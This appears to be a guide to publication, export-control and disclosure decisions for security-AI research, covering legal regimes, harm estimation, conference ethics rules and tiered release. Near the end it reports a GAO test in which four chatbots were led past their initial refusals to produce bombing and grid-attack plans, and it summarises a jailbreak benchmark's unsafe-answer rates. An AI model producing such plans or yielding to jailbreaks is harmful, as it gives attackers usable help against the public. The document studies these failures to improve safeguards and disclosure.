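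### US export control

Export control applies to information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department enforces, a researcher can export technology by emailing it abroad. Releasing it to a foreign national in an American laboratory is also an export, known as a deemed export. Without an exclusion for research, a university would have to check the nationality of every student on a project with controlled technology.

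The exclusion is in section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The EAR do not apply to such technology or software if the researchers intend to publish it, and they count as intending to publish only if they are free to do so without restriction. A team that accepts a sponsor's right to block publication is not free to do so, even if the sponsor never uses the right. Its results are therefore subject to the EAR from the start, including while foreign students are working on the research.

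Some forms of pre-publication review, in which a sponsor or government examines a text before it can be published, do not end the fundamental research exclusion. A review may check that a paper won't compromise patent rights, if the delay to publication is temporary. A sponsor may check that the paper doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies may also review the work of their own scientists. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* tells its researchers that only some sponsor reviews end the exclusion, and lists a requirement for the sponsor's approval among the terms that can. A sponsor's right to comment within 30 days usually does not.

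The results qualify again once all the restrictions have expired or the sponsor has removed them. If government-funded work has national security controls, the results qualify only if the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the contract about export law or the government's power to classify information does not count as such a control.

Whether a team that loses the exclusion needs a licence depends on the technology, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Much AI software can go to most countries without one. But someone now has to check before a file leaves the country or a foreign colleague opens it, and exporting without a required licence can lead to penalties even if the paper is later published in full.

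The exclusion in section 734.8 covers what the research produces, not controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers for the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security also notes that if researchers decide to keep part of their results restricted, that part may become subject to the EAR. A team that publishes a paper on automated hacking but withholds the code for safety reasons should therefore check the rules before sending the code to a trusted colleague abroad.

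Section 734.7, reproduced in eCFR's *Published*, excludes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) most unclassified technology and software that is already available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a library or on an open website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a journal's editors or reviewers, or to the organisers of an open conference, intending it to become public if accepted. The editors may be foreign. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication. Technology designed for military use may come under the State Department's separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which have narrower exclusions.

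### EU export control

Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items from the EU, including software and technology. Technology here means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A researcher exports technology by emailing it to someone outside the EU's customs territory, storing it where people there can open it, or describing it to them in a call. A Horizon Europe consortium with a British or Israeli partner may be exporting each time it updates a shared folder. Sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside the EU is generally not an export, although separate rules on technical assistance can apply to weapons-related work.

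The controlled items are in Annex I, which has no entry for AI as such. A model that matches faces doesn't need a licence merely because it uses machine learning. Several entries do cover things that a security-AI project might build:

| Entry | What it covers | Research it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005, 4D004 | Systems and software specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software | An AI agent built to write and deliver attacks |
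| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | A detailed method for making malware that escapes detection |
| 5A001.j | Systems that monitor internet traffic on large networks and map people's contacts | AI analysis of intercepted traffic |
| 5A004.b | Tools that get past a device's access controls and extract its data | Forensic tools for locked phones |
| 5D001.e | Police software that searches communications data and maps contacts or tracks people | AI analysis of phone records |

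Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to take or change data, or to run instructions supplied from outside. Annex I controls the tools and know-how for producing and delivering it, but not the intrusion software itself. Because control 4D004 applies to software "specially designed" for these purposes, it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, but it could cover software that turns the same model into an attack system. Control 4E001.c does not apply when researchers report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it.

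Exporting a listed item doesn't always require a licence. A general EU authorisation covers exports of many items to close partners such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, provided that the exporter meets its conditions. Annex I also exempts technology that is in the public domain, meaning available without restrictions on further distribution, and technology that is basic scientific research. Basic research is work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a practical goal. Software has a public-domain exemption but none for basic research, so code that a team doesn't release isn't exempt just because the project is theoretical.

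The EU's basic research exemption is narrower than the US exemption for fundamental research, which includes applied research as long as the results are intended for publication. The EU definition depends on the purpose of the work, and most police AI projects have a practical purpose because their funders asked for one. Such a project will usually have to rely on the public-domain exemption or show that its technology is not on the list.

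Article 5 adds a control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that knows of such an intended use must tell the authority. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission said that face recognition could count as a cyber-surveillance item if it can analyse stored video. Since the Horizon Europe security scrutiny may not cover repression by states, a project may first have to consider this use when a foreign police force asks for its software.

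### The Fouchier case

The best-known dispute over whether a scientific paper needs an export licence concerned research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam changed the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. They sent a paper to the American journal *Science*. While American officials and scientists argued over whether it should appear in full, the Dutch government said the researchers needed a licence to send the paper abroad, because the EU's dual-use list included the virus and the technology for producing it.

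Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest in April 2012. The ministry granted it within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus continued to contest the requirement because it did not want Dutch scientists to need the state's permission to publish.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work did not qualify for the basic-research exemption because it had a practical aim. It also held that the public-domain exemption did not apply because, although others had already published the techniques, the team's use of them and the result were new. The court also thought that it should read the exemptions narrowly because of rules against the spread of weapons.

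This reasoning puts scientists at a disadvantage. Nearly every worthwhile paper contains something new, so an exemption for information already in the public domain doesn't cover its first publication. Many researchers who study a basic mechanism also hope it will be useful, and say so in their grant applications. But the government could argue that a broad exemption would let anyone escape the controls by presenting instructions for a weapon as a paper.

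The Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds. Erasmus had received the licence it applied for, so it no longer had a legal interest in challenging the decision. The court did not decide whether the law had required a licence.

The case therefore settled very little. The 2013 ruling no longer stands, and no ruling that a manuscript is exempt has replaced it. Regulation 2021/821 replaced the law at issue and kept both exemptions in much the same form. No court has said how practical an aim must be before research stops being basic, or whether sending a paper to a foreign journal for publication counts as an export. The US rule favours authors on the second question, and the EU could remove much of the uncertainty by copying it. Because the ministry granted the licence, no court had to decide whether a refusal would violate the freedom of expression or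 of science.

An AI team could face the same problem with a paper on how to develop malware that evades detection. If the technology matches entry 4E001.c, the team should ask its national export authority for a written opinion before submission. Fouchier's licence took days, but only after months of publicity had made the paper urgent for ministers.

### UK secrecy and export law

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to Crown servants, including civil servants, and to government contractors. AI Security Institute staff are covered as civil servants, and outside researchers who provide services to a department may be covered as contractors. They commit an offence if, without lawful authority, they disclose certain information about defence, security, international relations or crime. In most cases the disclosure must also be damaging, but any unauthorised disclosure about security or intelligence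 by a member of the intelligence services is an offence. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a researcher can't justify a disclosure by the value of the finding. The safest protection is written authorisation from the department that supplied the information.

Great Britain's export rules still follow the EU regulation that was replaced in 2021, while Northern Ireland applies the current one. Both have similar exemptions for basic research and public-domain information. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers also may not regulate communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the release of information to the public, unless the interference is necessary and no greater than it needs to be. This limit on ministers' powers doesn't exempt individual papers from the rules made under the Act.

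### Personal data and material from investigations

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), permission to use personal data for research does not include permission to publish it. A team that lawfully trains a model on video from a railway station needs a separate legal basis to publish the video. Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify people and to data about criminal offences, and police AI projects often use both.

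The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but removing names is rarely enough to make data anonymous. A team that shares a dataset with one laboratory can forbid the recipients to identify anyone and check what other data they hold, but if it publishes the dataset, it has to consider everyone who might try to identify someone, including people who know a suspect or victim personally. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous either, according to a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. To treat a model as anonymous, developers have to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Before releasing a face-recognition model, a team should therefore try to recover the training images from it.

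Data from police files also come under the Law Enforcement Directive. A force that collected data for an investigation may use them for something else only if EU or national law authorises it, so an officer's permission is not enough. If the data came from another country's police, that country may also have limited how the data can be used.

Publishing material from an ongoing case can be illegal even when it identifies nobody. In Britain, publishing something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings can be contempt of court. German law makes it a crime to publish official documents from a criminal case word for word before a court has discussed them in public or the case has ended. Child abuse images can't be published anywhere in the EU or UK, and researchers need specific legal authority even to work with them.

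In most cases a project can still report how often its tool is wrong, but it must be careful with small numbers. If a table shows one false match in a named village in a given month, neighbours may be able to work out who was wrongly matched.

### Checklist before release

A team should first request the approvals that have no deadline, because these are the most likely to delay a paper. Where the table gives no legal time limit, the team should request approval at least a month before submission.

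| Rule | Who can clear the text | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The agency that classified the information | No general limit; often months |
| US defence contract with clause 252.204-7000 | The contracting officer; subcontractors ask through the main contractor | Request at least 10 business days before release; no deadline for the answer |
| CUI or distribution statements B to F | The government office responsible for the document | Depends on the office |
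| US export control | The university's export-control officer decides whether the exclusion applies; the Bureau of Industry and Security grants licences | Days for the internal check; in principle up to 90 days for a licence, not counting pauses |
| EU export control | The institution's export-control officer, then the national licensing authority | Days for the internal check; weeks or months for a licence, depending on the country |
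| UK export control | The Export Control Joint Unit | Target of 20 working days for most standard licences |
| UK Official Secrets Act | The department or police force that supplied the information, in writing | No general limit |
| Personal data in the EU | The organisation responsible for the data, on its data protection officer's advice | Days or weeks; if a high risk remains, the data protection authority has 8 weeks to advise and can take 6 more |
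| Material from an investigation | The police force that supplied it, and the prosecutor or court in charge of the case | Weeks; for a live case, possibly until it ends |

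## Assessing the harm a publication could do

Grant terms and the law rule out some publications but leave researchers to judge most results themselves. Before they can choose a form of release, they need to estimate how much harm a result could do, and a general worry that terrorists might read the paper gives them little to go on. Five questions make the judgement more concrete:

1. Who would use the result to do harm?
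2. Which missing step would it give them?
3. How much of it is already public or easy to work out?
4. How quickly could defenders respond?
5. Who would suffer the harm?

### Working through the questions

Researchers should describe a specific attacker's aim, skill and budget, because a paper that is useless to one attacker may be what another needs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) places the attackers who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A hostile intelligence service may already have the result, and a petty thief may not be able to use it. The form of the material also affects who benefits. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled attackers who would not have had the idea, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford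 to train their own.

Since 2020, AI has probably made it easier both to apply published findings and to discover them independently. For example, someone who can't follow a paper can ask a model to turn it into working code.

An attack usually takes several steps, and a publication helps an attacker only if it supplies one that the attacker lacks. For example, a smuggler has to obtain a weapon, pack it and get it past the checkpoint. A paper on weapon detection wouldn't help the smuggler obtain a weapon, but it could help them pack it in a way that is harder to detect.

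A team can search the literature to find out what is already public, then give a capable AI model only that material and see whether it can work out the missing step. The team must not type the restricted finding itself into a commercial chatbot. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that another group would soon publish the same thing anyway. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to take, because otherwise every team could publish on the grounds that the others will. This rule doesn't apply to attackers who would find the result on their own, whom they count separately.

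How quickly defenders can respond depends on whether a remedy exists, what it costs and how many people have to adopt it. A company can repair a website centrally in an afternoon, but a flaw in door locks lasts until somebody replaces each lock.

The people a publication could harm often had no part in the research. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that publication can itself cause harm, for example by exposing sensitive information or giving attackers a tool. A team should also list those who would be harmed if it did not publish, such as an airport that buys a product without knowing its weaknesses.

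### The 61% finding

Suppose tests in the invented baggage-screening project show that the prototype detects 94% of weapons and imitation explosives on average, but only 61% when they are packed with other objects in one particular arrangement. If that arrangement makes up 5% of the test scans, the prototype detects nearly 96% of everything else, so the weakness barely lowers the average. A smuggler who knows about the arrangement can use it every time, which raises the chance of getting past the prototype from 6% to 39%.

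The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a guidance note for applicants, suggests nine questions for identifying misuse. The project might answer them as follows:

| Question, shortened | Answer for the baggage project |
|---|---|
| Could the results harm people, animals or the environment, as they are or after changes? | Yes, if they help someone get a weapon onto an aircraft |
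| Could they directly harm the security of individuals, groups or states? | Yes, if scanners now in use have the same weakness |
| Could unauthorised disclosure damage EU or national interests? | Yes, on the same condition |
| Does the work involve surveillance technology? | Not as planned, but linking scans to passengers' names would change that |
| What would happen if the results fell into the wrong hands? | A smuggler would pack every bag in the weak arrangement |
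| Could they serve other purposes, and would those be unethical? | A government could retrain the model to look for cameras or leaflets |
| Does the work involve minorities, vulnerable groups or profiling? | Not by design, but false alarms may affect people with medical devices more often |
| Could criminals or terrorists use the results? | Yes, especially the arrangement and the alarm settings |
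| Could they lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons? | No |

The answer about cameras and leaflets shows that the note covers repression, which the briefings on security scrutiny do not. Applicants have to use the ethics part of the proposal to address misuse unrelated to security, so the partners should describe the risk of repression there. The note is more useful for finding risks than for weighing them. For most security-AI projects, the answer to several of its questions would be yes, and the Commission doesn't say how many yes answers, or which ones, should stop a publication.

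One example the European Commission gives is a team whose findings about weaknesses at particular airports could help someone plan an attack there. Whether the 61% finding is that serious depends on why the model fails. If the training data contained too few examples of the arrangement, retraining may solve the problem, and the weakness affects only a prototype that no airport uses. If the other objects block the X-rays, retraining won't help much, and scanners now in use probably share the weakness. In that case, the partners should put the finding in the CONFIDENTIAL report on those scanners and publish nothing about it.

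If the fault is only in the prototype, the partners should keep the arrangement out of the public report but ask the granting authority to approve publishing both figures. A smuggler could learn from the 61% that a gap exists, which anyone would expect of a prototype, but not where it is. Readers who see only the 94% would think the model performs much more evenly than it does. The report should also state how many scans each figure rests on. With 100 scans of the arrangement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

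Before release, the partners need to check that their other publications don't reveal the arrangement. Their method for generating artificial scans is public, and someone might use it to train a similar model and search that model for weaknesses. If the authority refuses to release the 61% figure, the report should at least say that detection was much worse for some arrangements. If it refuses that too, the partners should leave out the 94% figure, because the grant requires accurate public information and they would know the number misleads. The manufacturer, the two airports and the aviation authority should get the full finding in any case.

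### How the harm and benefit change

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. All the numbers here are invented, apart from the rates above. Suppose airports already use the model, and retraining can repair it. Two smugglers know the arrangement, and each makes one attempt a month. A full publication would teach it to ten more. The manufacturer would need 12 months to repair the model if nobody published, but publicity would cut this to 3. The number of additional weapons missed is then:

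informed smugglers × attempts per month × added chance of success × months until repair

If the team stays silent, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.33 × 12, or about 7.9 weapons. If it publishes, it gives 12 × 1 × 0.33 × 3, or about 11.9, so publication does more harm than good. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Change to the example | Weapons missed if silent | Weapons missed if published |
|---|---|---|
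| None | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Publicity cuts the repair time to 1 month | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| The repair takes 12 months either way | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| 50 smugglers learn from the paper instead of 10 | 7.9 | 51.5 |
| 20 smugglers already know instead of 2 | 79.2 | 29.7 |
| The arrangement adds 3 percentage points instead of 33 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Publication reduces the harm only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the number of informed attackers. In the original example, it makes the repair four times as fast but gives six times as many smugglers the knowledge, so it increases the harm. Lower uplift doesn't reverse this result, but it makes the harm so small that other benefits, such as better research or a fairer comparison of products, could easily outweigh it.

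### What weak estimates can still settle

Nobody knows how many smugglers have discovered a particular arrangement. Police learn mainly about those they catch, and publicity may create new attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes similar problems for AI risk in general. In 1975 American engineers could estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures and assigning each a probability. This works when people can specify in advance how a system may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that general-purpose AI doesn't meet that condition. It also finds that the usual models of cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts.

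The manufacturer should know roughly how long a repair takes, and an experiment like those the UK institute plans can measure uplift. The number of attackers is usually the least reliable input, and it can decide the outcome. In the example, publication becomes better than silence when the number of smugglers who already know the arrangement rises from three to four. No intelligence service can count that precisely, so the calculation can't settle the choice between silence and full publication.

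But it can still show that a third option is better than both. If a private warning to the manufacturer also led to a repair within three months, smugglers would get only about 2.0 additional weapons through, since nobody else would learn the arrangement. As long as the manufacturer acts, this option is better than the other two however many smugglers already know. Leaving the arrangement out of a paper is a similarly safe choice, because it removes most of the uplift, and readers who only want to know how well the model works lose little.

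The team can also identify which fact would change its decision. In the original example, the benefits of publication equal its harms if it leads to a repair within two months, so the team should ask the manufacturer whether that is likely before spending weeks estimating the number of smugglers. Where a single number would be a guess, it is more honest to give a range or a band such as "low" or "high", provided the team writes down its assumptions so others can challenge them.

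### The dispute over secrecy

Specialists in software security have long argued that hiding a flaw rarely gives lasting protection. Hall and colleagues add that relying on secrecy gives a system's owners a false sense of security and, in the field's experience, tends to make systems less robust over time. They also defend "attack papers", which describe how to break a system, if the papers also offer something useful beyond the attack, such as a remedy.

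AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 text generator because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly so that defenders could study it.

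Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the argument works for software because software is unusually easy to repair. Developers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. The weaknesses that AI exploits are often social and even harder to remove. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no patch can change.

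Defenders of publication answer that the same research helps to detect AI fakes, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use detectors too. When Grover's developers discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Running detectors on every telephone call would also be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

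People can sometimes defend against an attack that has no software patch. A company that knows about cloned voices, for example, can call an executive back to confirm a request before it sends money. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that people can counter many misuses by changing their habits or institutions, but think this will usually cost more than a software update. They consider only the effect on security, however. Openness benefits science, economic growth and public control of research, and those benefits may justify a publication that makes attacks somewhat easier.

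The assumption that few people outside AI research could have the original insights is also weaker now. In the UK institute's test, a model broke into a simulated network for about $50 of computing. If attackers can find a flaw that cheaply, secrecy gives less protection and defenders need to hear about it sooner. That is a good reason to tell those who can act on it, but not a reason to give everyone the working attack.

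*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that secrecy makes claims of safety impossible to check. It finds that in most machine learning, researchers have to share more evidence for more important claims, but that the reverse is true for claims that an advanced model is safe enough to release. Companies often publish a score without the test questions or the reasons for the threshold, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

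The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Hall and colleagues don't demand that every detail be made public, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps once the maker has had time to repair them. The main test is whether the people who would learn the secret can do anything useful with it. Peter Swire, a legal scholar whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, noted that programmers who read open code can repair it, whereas an army gains little by showing outsiders where its land mines are. By that test, the baggage project is right to publish its false-alarm figures, but it should disclose the weak arrangement to the manufacturer rather than the public, because a passenger who learns about it can do nothing to make the flight safer.

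### How conferences and journals check the decision

Authors have an interest in finding their own work safe to publish, so someone else should check it. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a programme committee of other researchers decides which papers to accept. Two important conferences for security-AI research are the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading venues in computer security, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

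For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix on ethics, and the organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. In its guidelines, USENIX asks authors to list everyone the research might affect, describe the harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and to publish it. Authors should not pick the decision they want and then look for an argument to support it. USENIX accepts that the right decision is sometimes not to publish finished work. Approval from a university ethics board isn't enough, because such boards often know little about computer security.

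Under the 2027 rules, which apply to papers due on 26 January, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for help. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The committee expects established methods to need little discussion, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or serious risks.

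Authors must still include an appendix on open science that tells reviewers where to find the paper's artefacts (the code, data, models and other materials needed to check it) or explains why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts adversarial risk (the danger that attackers will use the material) as a reason to keep an artefact from the public. It still wants reviewers to see the artefact if possible, and it accepts a paper only on condition that authors release everything that can be public. In its 2026 call for artefacts, USENIX said authors might withhold attack code for an unrepaired flaw, for example, but expected them to share the rest.

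Under the 2027 rules, a team can submit a paper without explaining why publication is safe, but it must give a reason for withholding an artefact. That makes sense for most papers, because few are dangerous and missing code often makes results hard to check. A team with a risky result should write the ethics appendix anyway. In Horizon Europe projects, reviewers also count as outsiders under the grant, so the baggage team would need the granting authority's written approval before uploading its restricted test scans, even though reviewers must keep them confidential.

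NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact, but doesn't require a separate section on broader impacts. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) asks for enough information to reproduce the results, and for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The handbook gives no rule for cases where these two requests conflict. NeurIPS doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy or liberty. Taken literally, the discouraged category would include much AI research for police, so researchers who submit such work should explain how they have limited that use.

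If the NeurIPS programme committee has concerns about a paper, it can ask ethics reviewers to point out harms and suggest changes. NeurIPS (2026) describes their role as advisory, and the committee alone decides whether to accept the paper. It rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, so most authors whose papers are referred can expect a request to revise. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's published status, but by then readers may have copies.

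Some venues rely more on the judgement of their chairs or editors. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewers tick a box if a paper worries them. The programme chairs then examine the concern and may appoint additional reviewers, following the practices of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals (FAccT, 2026). At a journal, the editor usually examines such concerns and can ask a security specialist to read the manuscript. The quality of the check then depends on whether the editor recognises the danger and knows whom to ask.

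Vishwarupe and colleagues have proposed a way for NeurIPS to reconcile openness with restraint, but NeurIPS has not adopted it. Authors who can release their evidence could make the usual claims. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the evidence, and the authors could make a strong but qualified claim. If even a panel couldn't see the evidence, the authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The proposal concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, but its principle would also suit the baggage project. If no outsider can examine the test scans, the partners may report that the model detected 94% of the items in their own test, but they shouldn't claim that it is good enough for airports.

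### What published papers show about ethics

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined how often authors discuss such decisions. They read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, before USENIX required an ethics section, and classified the discussion of ethics in each. Several coders compared their judgements on the first 460 papers. A single coder then classified each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random 10% of the total.

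| What the paper contained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
| A separate ethics section | 270 | 23% |
| A mention of disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 | 22% |
| A discussion of balancing or reducing risks against benefits | 159 | 14% |

Of the 116 papers on studies involving people, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the other papers. Researchers who study people usually have to go through an ethics board and have standard topics to cover, such as consent, while those who build attack tools often have neither.

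The 73% figure doesn't measure how many authors ignored ethics. Many of the papers it counts contained proofs or system designs and reported no specific flaw, so they may have had less to discuss, although a general method for finding flaws can also help attackers. Page limits and a lack of incentives may have kept discussions out of other papers. The study also covers only accepted papers at four conferences in one year, and its coders may have missed unusually worded discussions.

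Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers to learn what happens before publication. Many said they discussed ethics with colleagues early on, and several had dropped ideas because they saw no acceptable way to do the research. Abandoned projects produce no papers, so the published record misses some of the most careful decisions. But the team found the interviewees through its professional network, and they had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably cared more about it than most researchers. They may also have presented their own conduct favourably.

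An ethics section doesn't prove good conduct. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. One interviewee, who also reviews papers, said reviewers can only "determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up". Making the section compulsory may not lead researchers to think more about ethics, and several interviewees feared that stricter rules would encourage people to have a language model write it. The researchers report that the USENIX requirement surprised many authors when it took effect for 2025, and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round, mainly because of missing ethics sections. That rate shows that the conference enforced its rule, but not that the rejected research was more harmful than the rest.

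USENIX has made the section optional again, so researchers could compare papers from before, during and after the requirement to see how it changed what authors write. Researchers would need project records, including those of teams that decided not to publish, to find out whether the requirement changed what authors do.

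## Choosing which version to release, to whom and when

Once a team has judged how much harm a result could do, it can usually release the paper, the code, the test data and the detailed scores to different readers on different dates. A team that makes a single decision for all of them tends to publish something dangerous or withhold something useful.

### The forms of release

Most releases combine two or more of these seven forms:

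| Form | What it protects | What replication loses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Nothing | Low at first, but someone has to maintain the code and data | The team notices a dangerous part after others have copied it |
| Aggregated results | Individual people, systems and weak points | Readers can't check what lies behind a total | Low | Readers subtract one total from another and recover a detail |
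| Redaction | Selected details | The steps that the team removed | Hours of expert reading for every document | The surrounding text or a picture gives the detail away |
| Controlled access | Material that could help a stranger do harm | Little for approved reviewers, nearly everything for others | High, since someone must check applicants and store the material for years | The host runs out of money, or approves only its friends |
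| Delay | A weakness that someone is repairing | Nothing in the end | Low, except to researchers who need the publication | Nobody sets an end date |
| Staged release | The public, if trouble shows up at an early stage | Early readers can test only a weaker version | Someone has to watch for misuse between stages | The next stage follows on schedule, whatever happened in the last one |
| Public notice that something is withheld | The whole finding | Everything except the knowledge that it exists | Very low | The notice points to the secret, or becomes a routine excuse |

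A notice that material has been withheld adds little protection, but its absence can mislead. If a report lists nine weaknesses and omits a tenth without notice, a reader may conclude that the system has only nine. A useful notice gives the kind of material withheld, the reason in general terms and the date when the decision will be reviewed.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls for tiered disclosure without setting out the tiers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, proposes a ladder with four levels:

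| Level | What the team releases |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows it, the test procedure and aggregated results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would give others a dangerous capability |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to outsiders whom the team has checked and who accept conditions |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now; the material itself once the risk has fallen |

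A higher level doesn't always mean more secrecy, because L3 material eventually reaches everyone, while L2 material may stay within a small group permanently. One project can use all four levels, for example by releasing its method at L0 and its attack prompts at L2. The ladder has no level for findings that should never be released or whose existence is secret, so it can't replace the EU's classification markings.

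Under the more original part of the proposal, at least three people would review each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the field. They would sign a form that describes who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when the decision comes up for review. If any of the five answers is missing, the restriction would fail. A public log would then record the level, the categories of material withheld, the review date and the reviewers' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction before a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new.

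A project can use the form even if no funder has adopted the ladder. Completing it takes an afternoon and prevents the most common fault in these decisions, an indefinite restriction that nobody can later explain. A Horizon Europe project could give this task to its security advisory board. Naming the reviewers publicly is a poor idea for some police projects, because a board member may be an officer who works on terrorism cases. Those projects could give the names to the funder instead.

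### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO used several of these forms in one document. In spring 2026 its staff used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to produce attack plans, two for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The staff consulted experts about which parts of the plans they could safely check, and confirmed that the information was good enough to act on.

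GAO named all four platforms but did not disclose which one produced which plan. It randomly assigned each platform one of the two scenarios and a letter from A to D. For each letter, the public table lists the type of attack, the kind of target, how precisely the platform specified the timing, and whether it at first refused. The report also contains a re-created timeline with redactions, a modified version of an image Platform C made, and a simulation of Platform D's target map instead of the original. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the agency removed specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with the companies if they asked.

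Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, notes that the 61-page report includes replies from all four companies. They range from about six pages from Anthropic to one from SpaceXAI. The companies said they were still improving their safeguards. Printing the replies is fair to the companies, but it puts signed letters next to anonymous results. If a company had defended its record on questions about the power grid, it would have revealed which scenario was its own. Someone therefore has to check the replies for such clues before publication.

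Pictures can also help a reader identify a platform. Platform C made an image, so a reader who knew which of the four platforms could make such images in spring 2026 might be able to rule some out. Ruling out two would leave an even chance of guessing correctly.

Identifying Platform C would not matter much, because readers already know that all four platforms failed. Using letters instead of names does more to prevent headlines that unfairly rank the platforms. ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, and the platforms had different tasks.

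ABC News could still report the types of attack and target, and some of the advice that one platform had given on avoiding police attention. The advice was general, and a would-be attacker learns from the report mainly that chatbots can help. Some attackers already knew that, since gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan shootings, according to the authorities there.

The public version was detailed enough for its most important reader, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work and announced hearings based on it. It is much less useful to a school or ministry choosing between the four products, or to a researcher who wants to repeat the test. The companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the spring, but nobody can verify that from the report because it omits the prompts and model versions. GAO could solve much of this problem by giving both to a government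 evaluator such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which could rerun the test and publish only whether the products still produced the plans.

GAO finished the report on 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November. The delay probably came from GAO's usual practice of letting the legislator who requested a report hold it for up to 30 days, not from security concerns.

### How MLCommons decided what to withhold

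MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to compare systems because comparison is the purpose of a benchmark. Its test measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for eight models that anyone can download. Across the eight models, about 11% of answers to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with about 19% when the same requests were placed inside a jailbreak.

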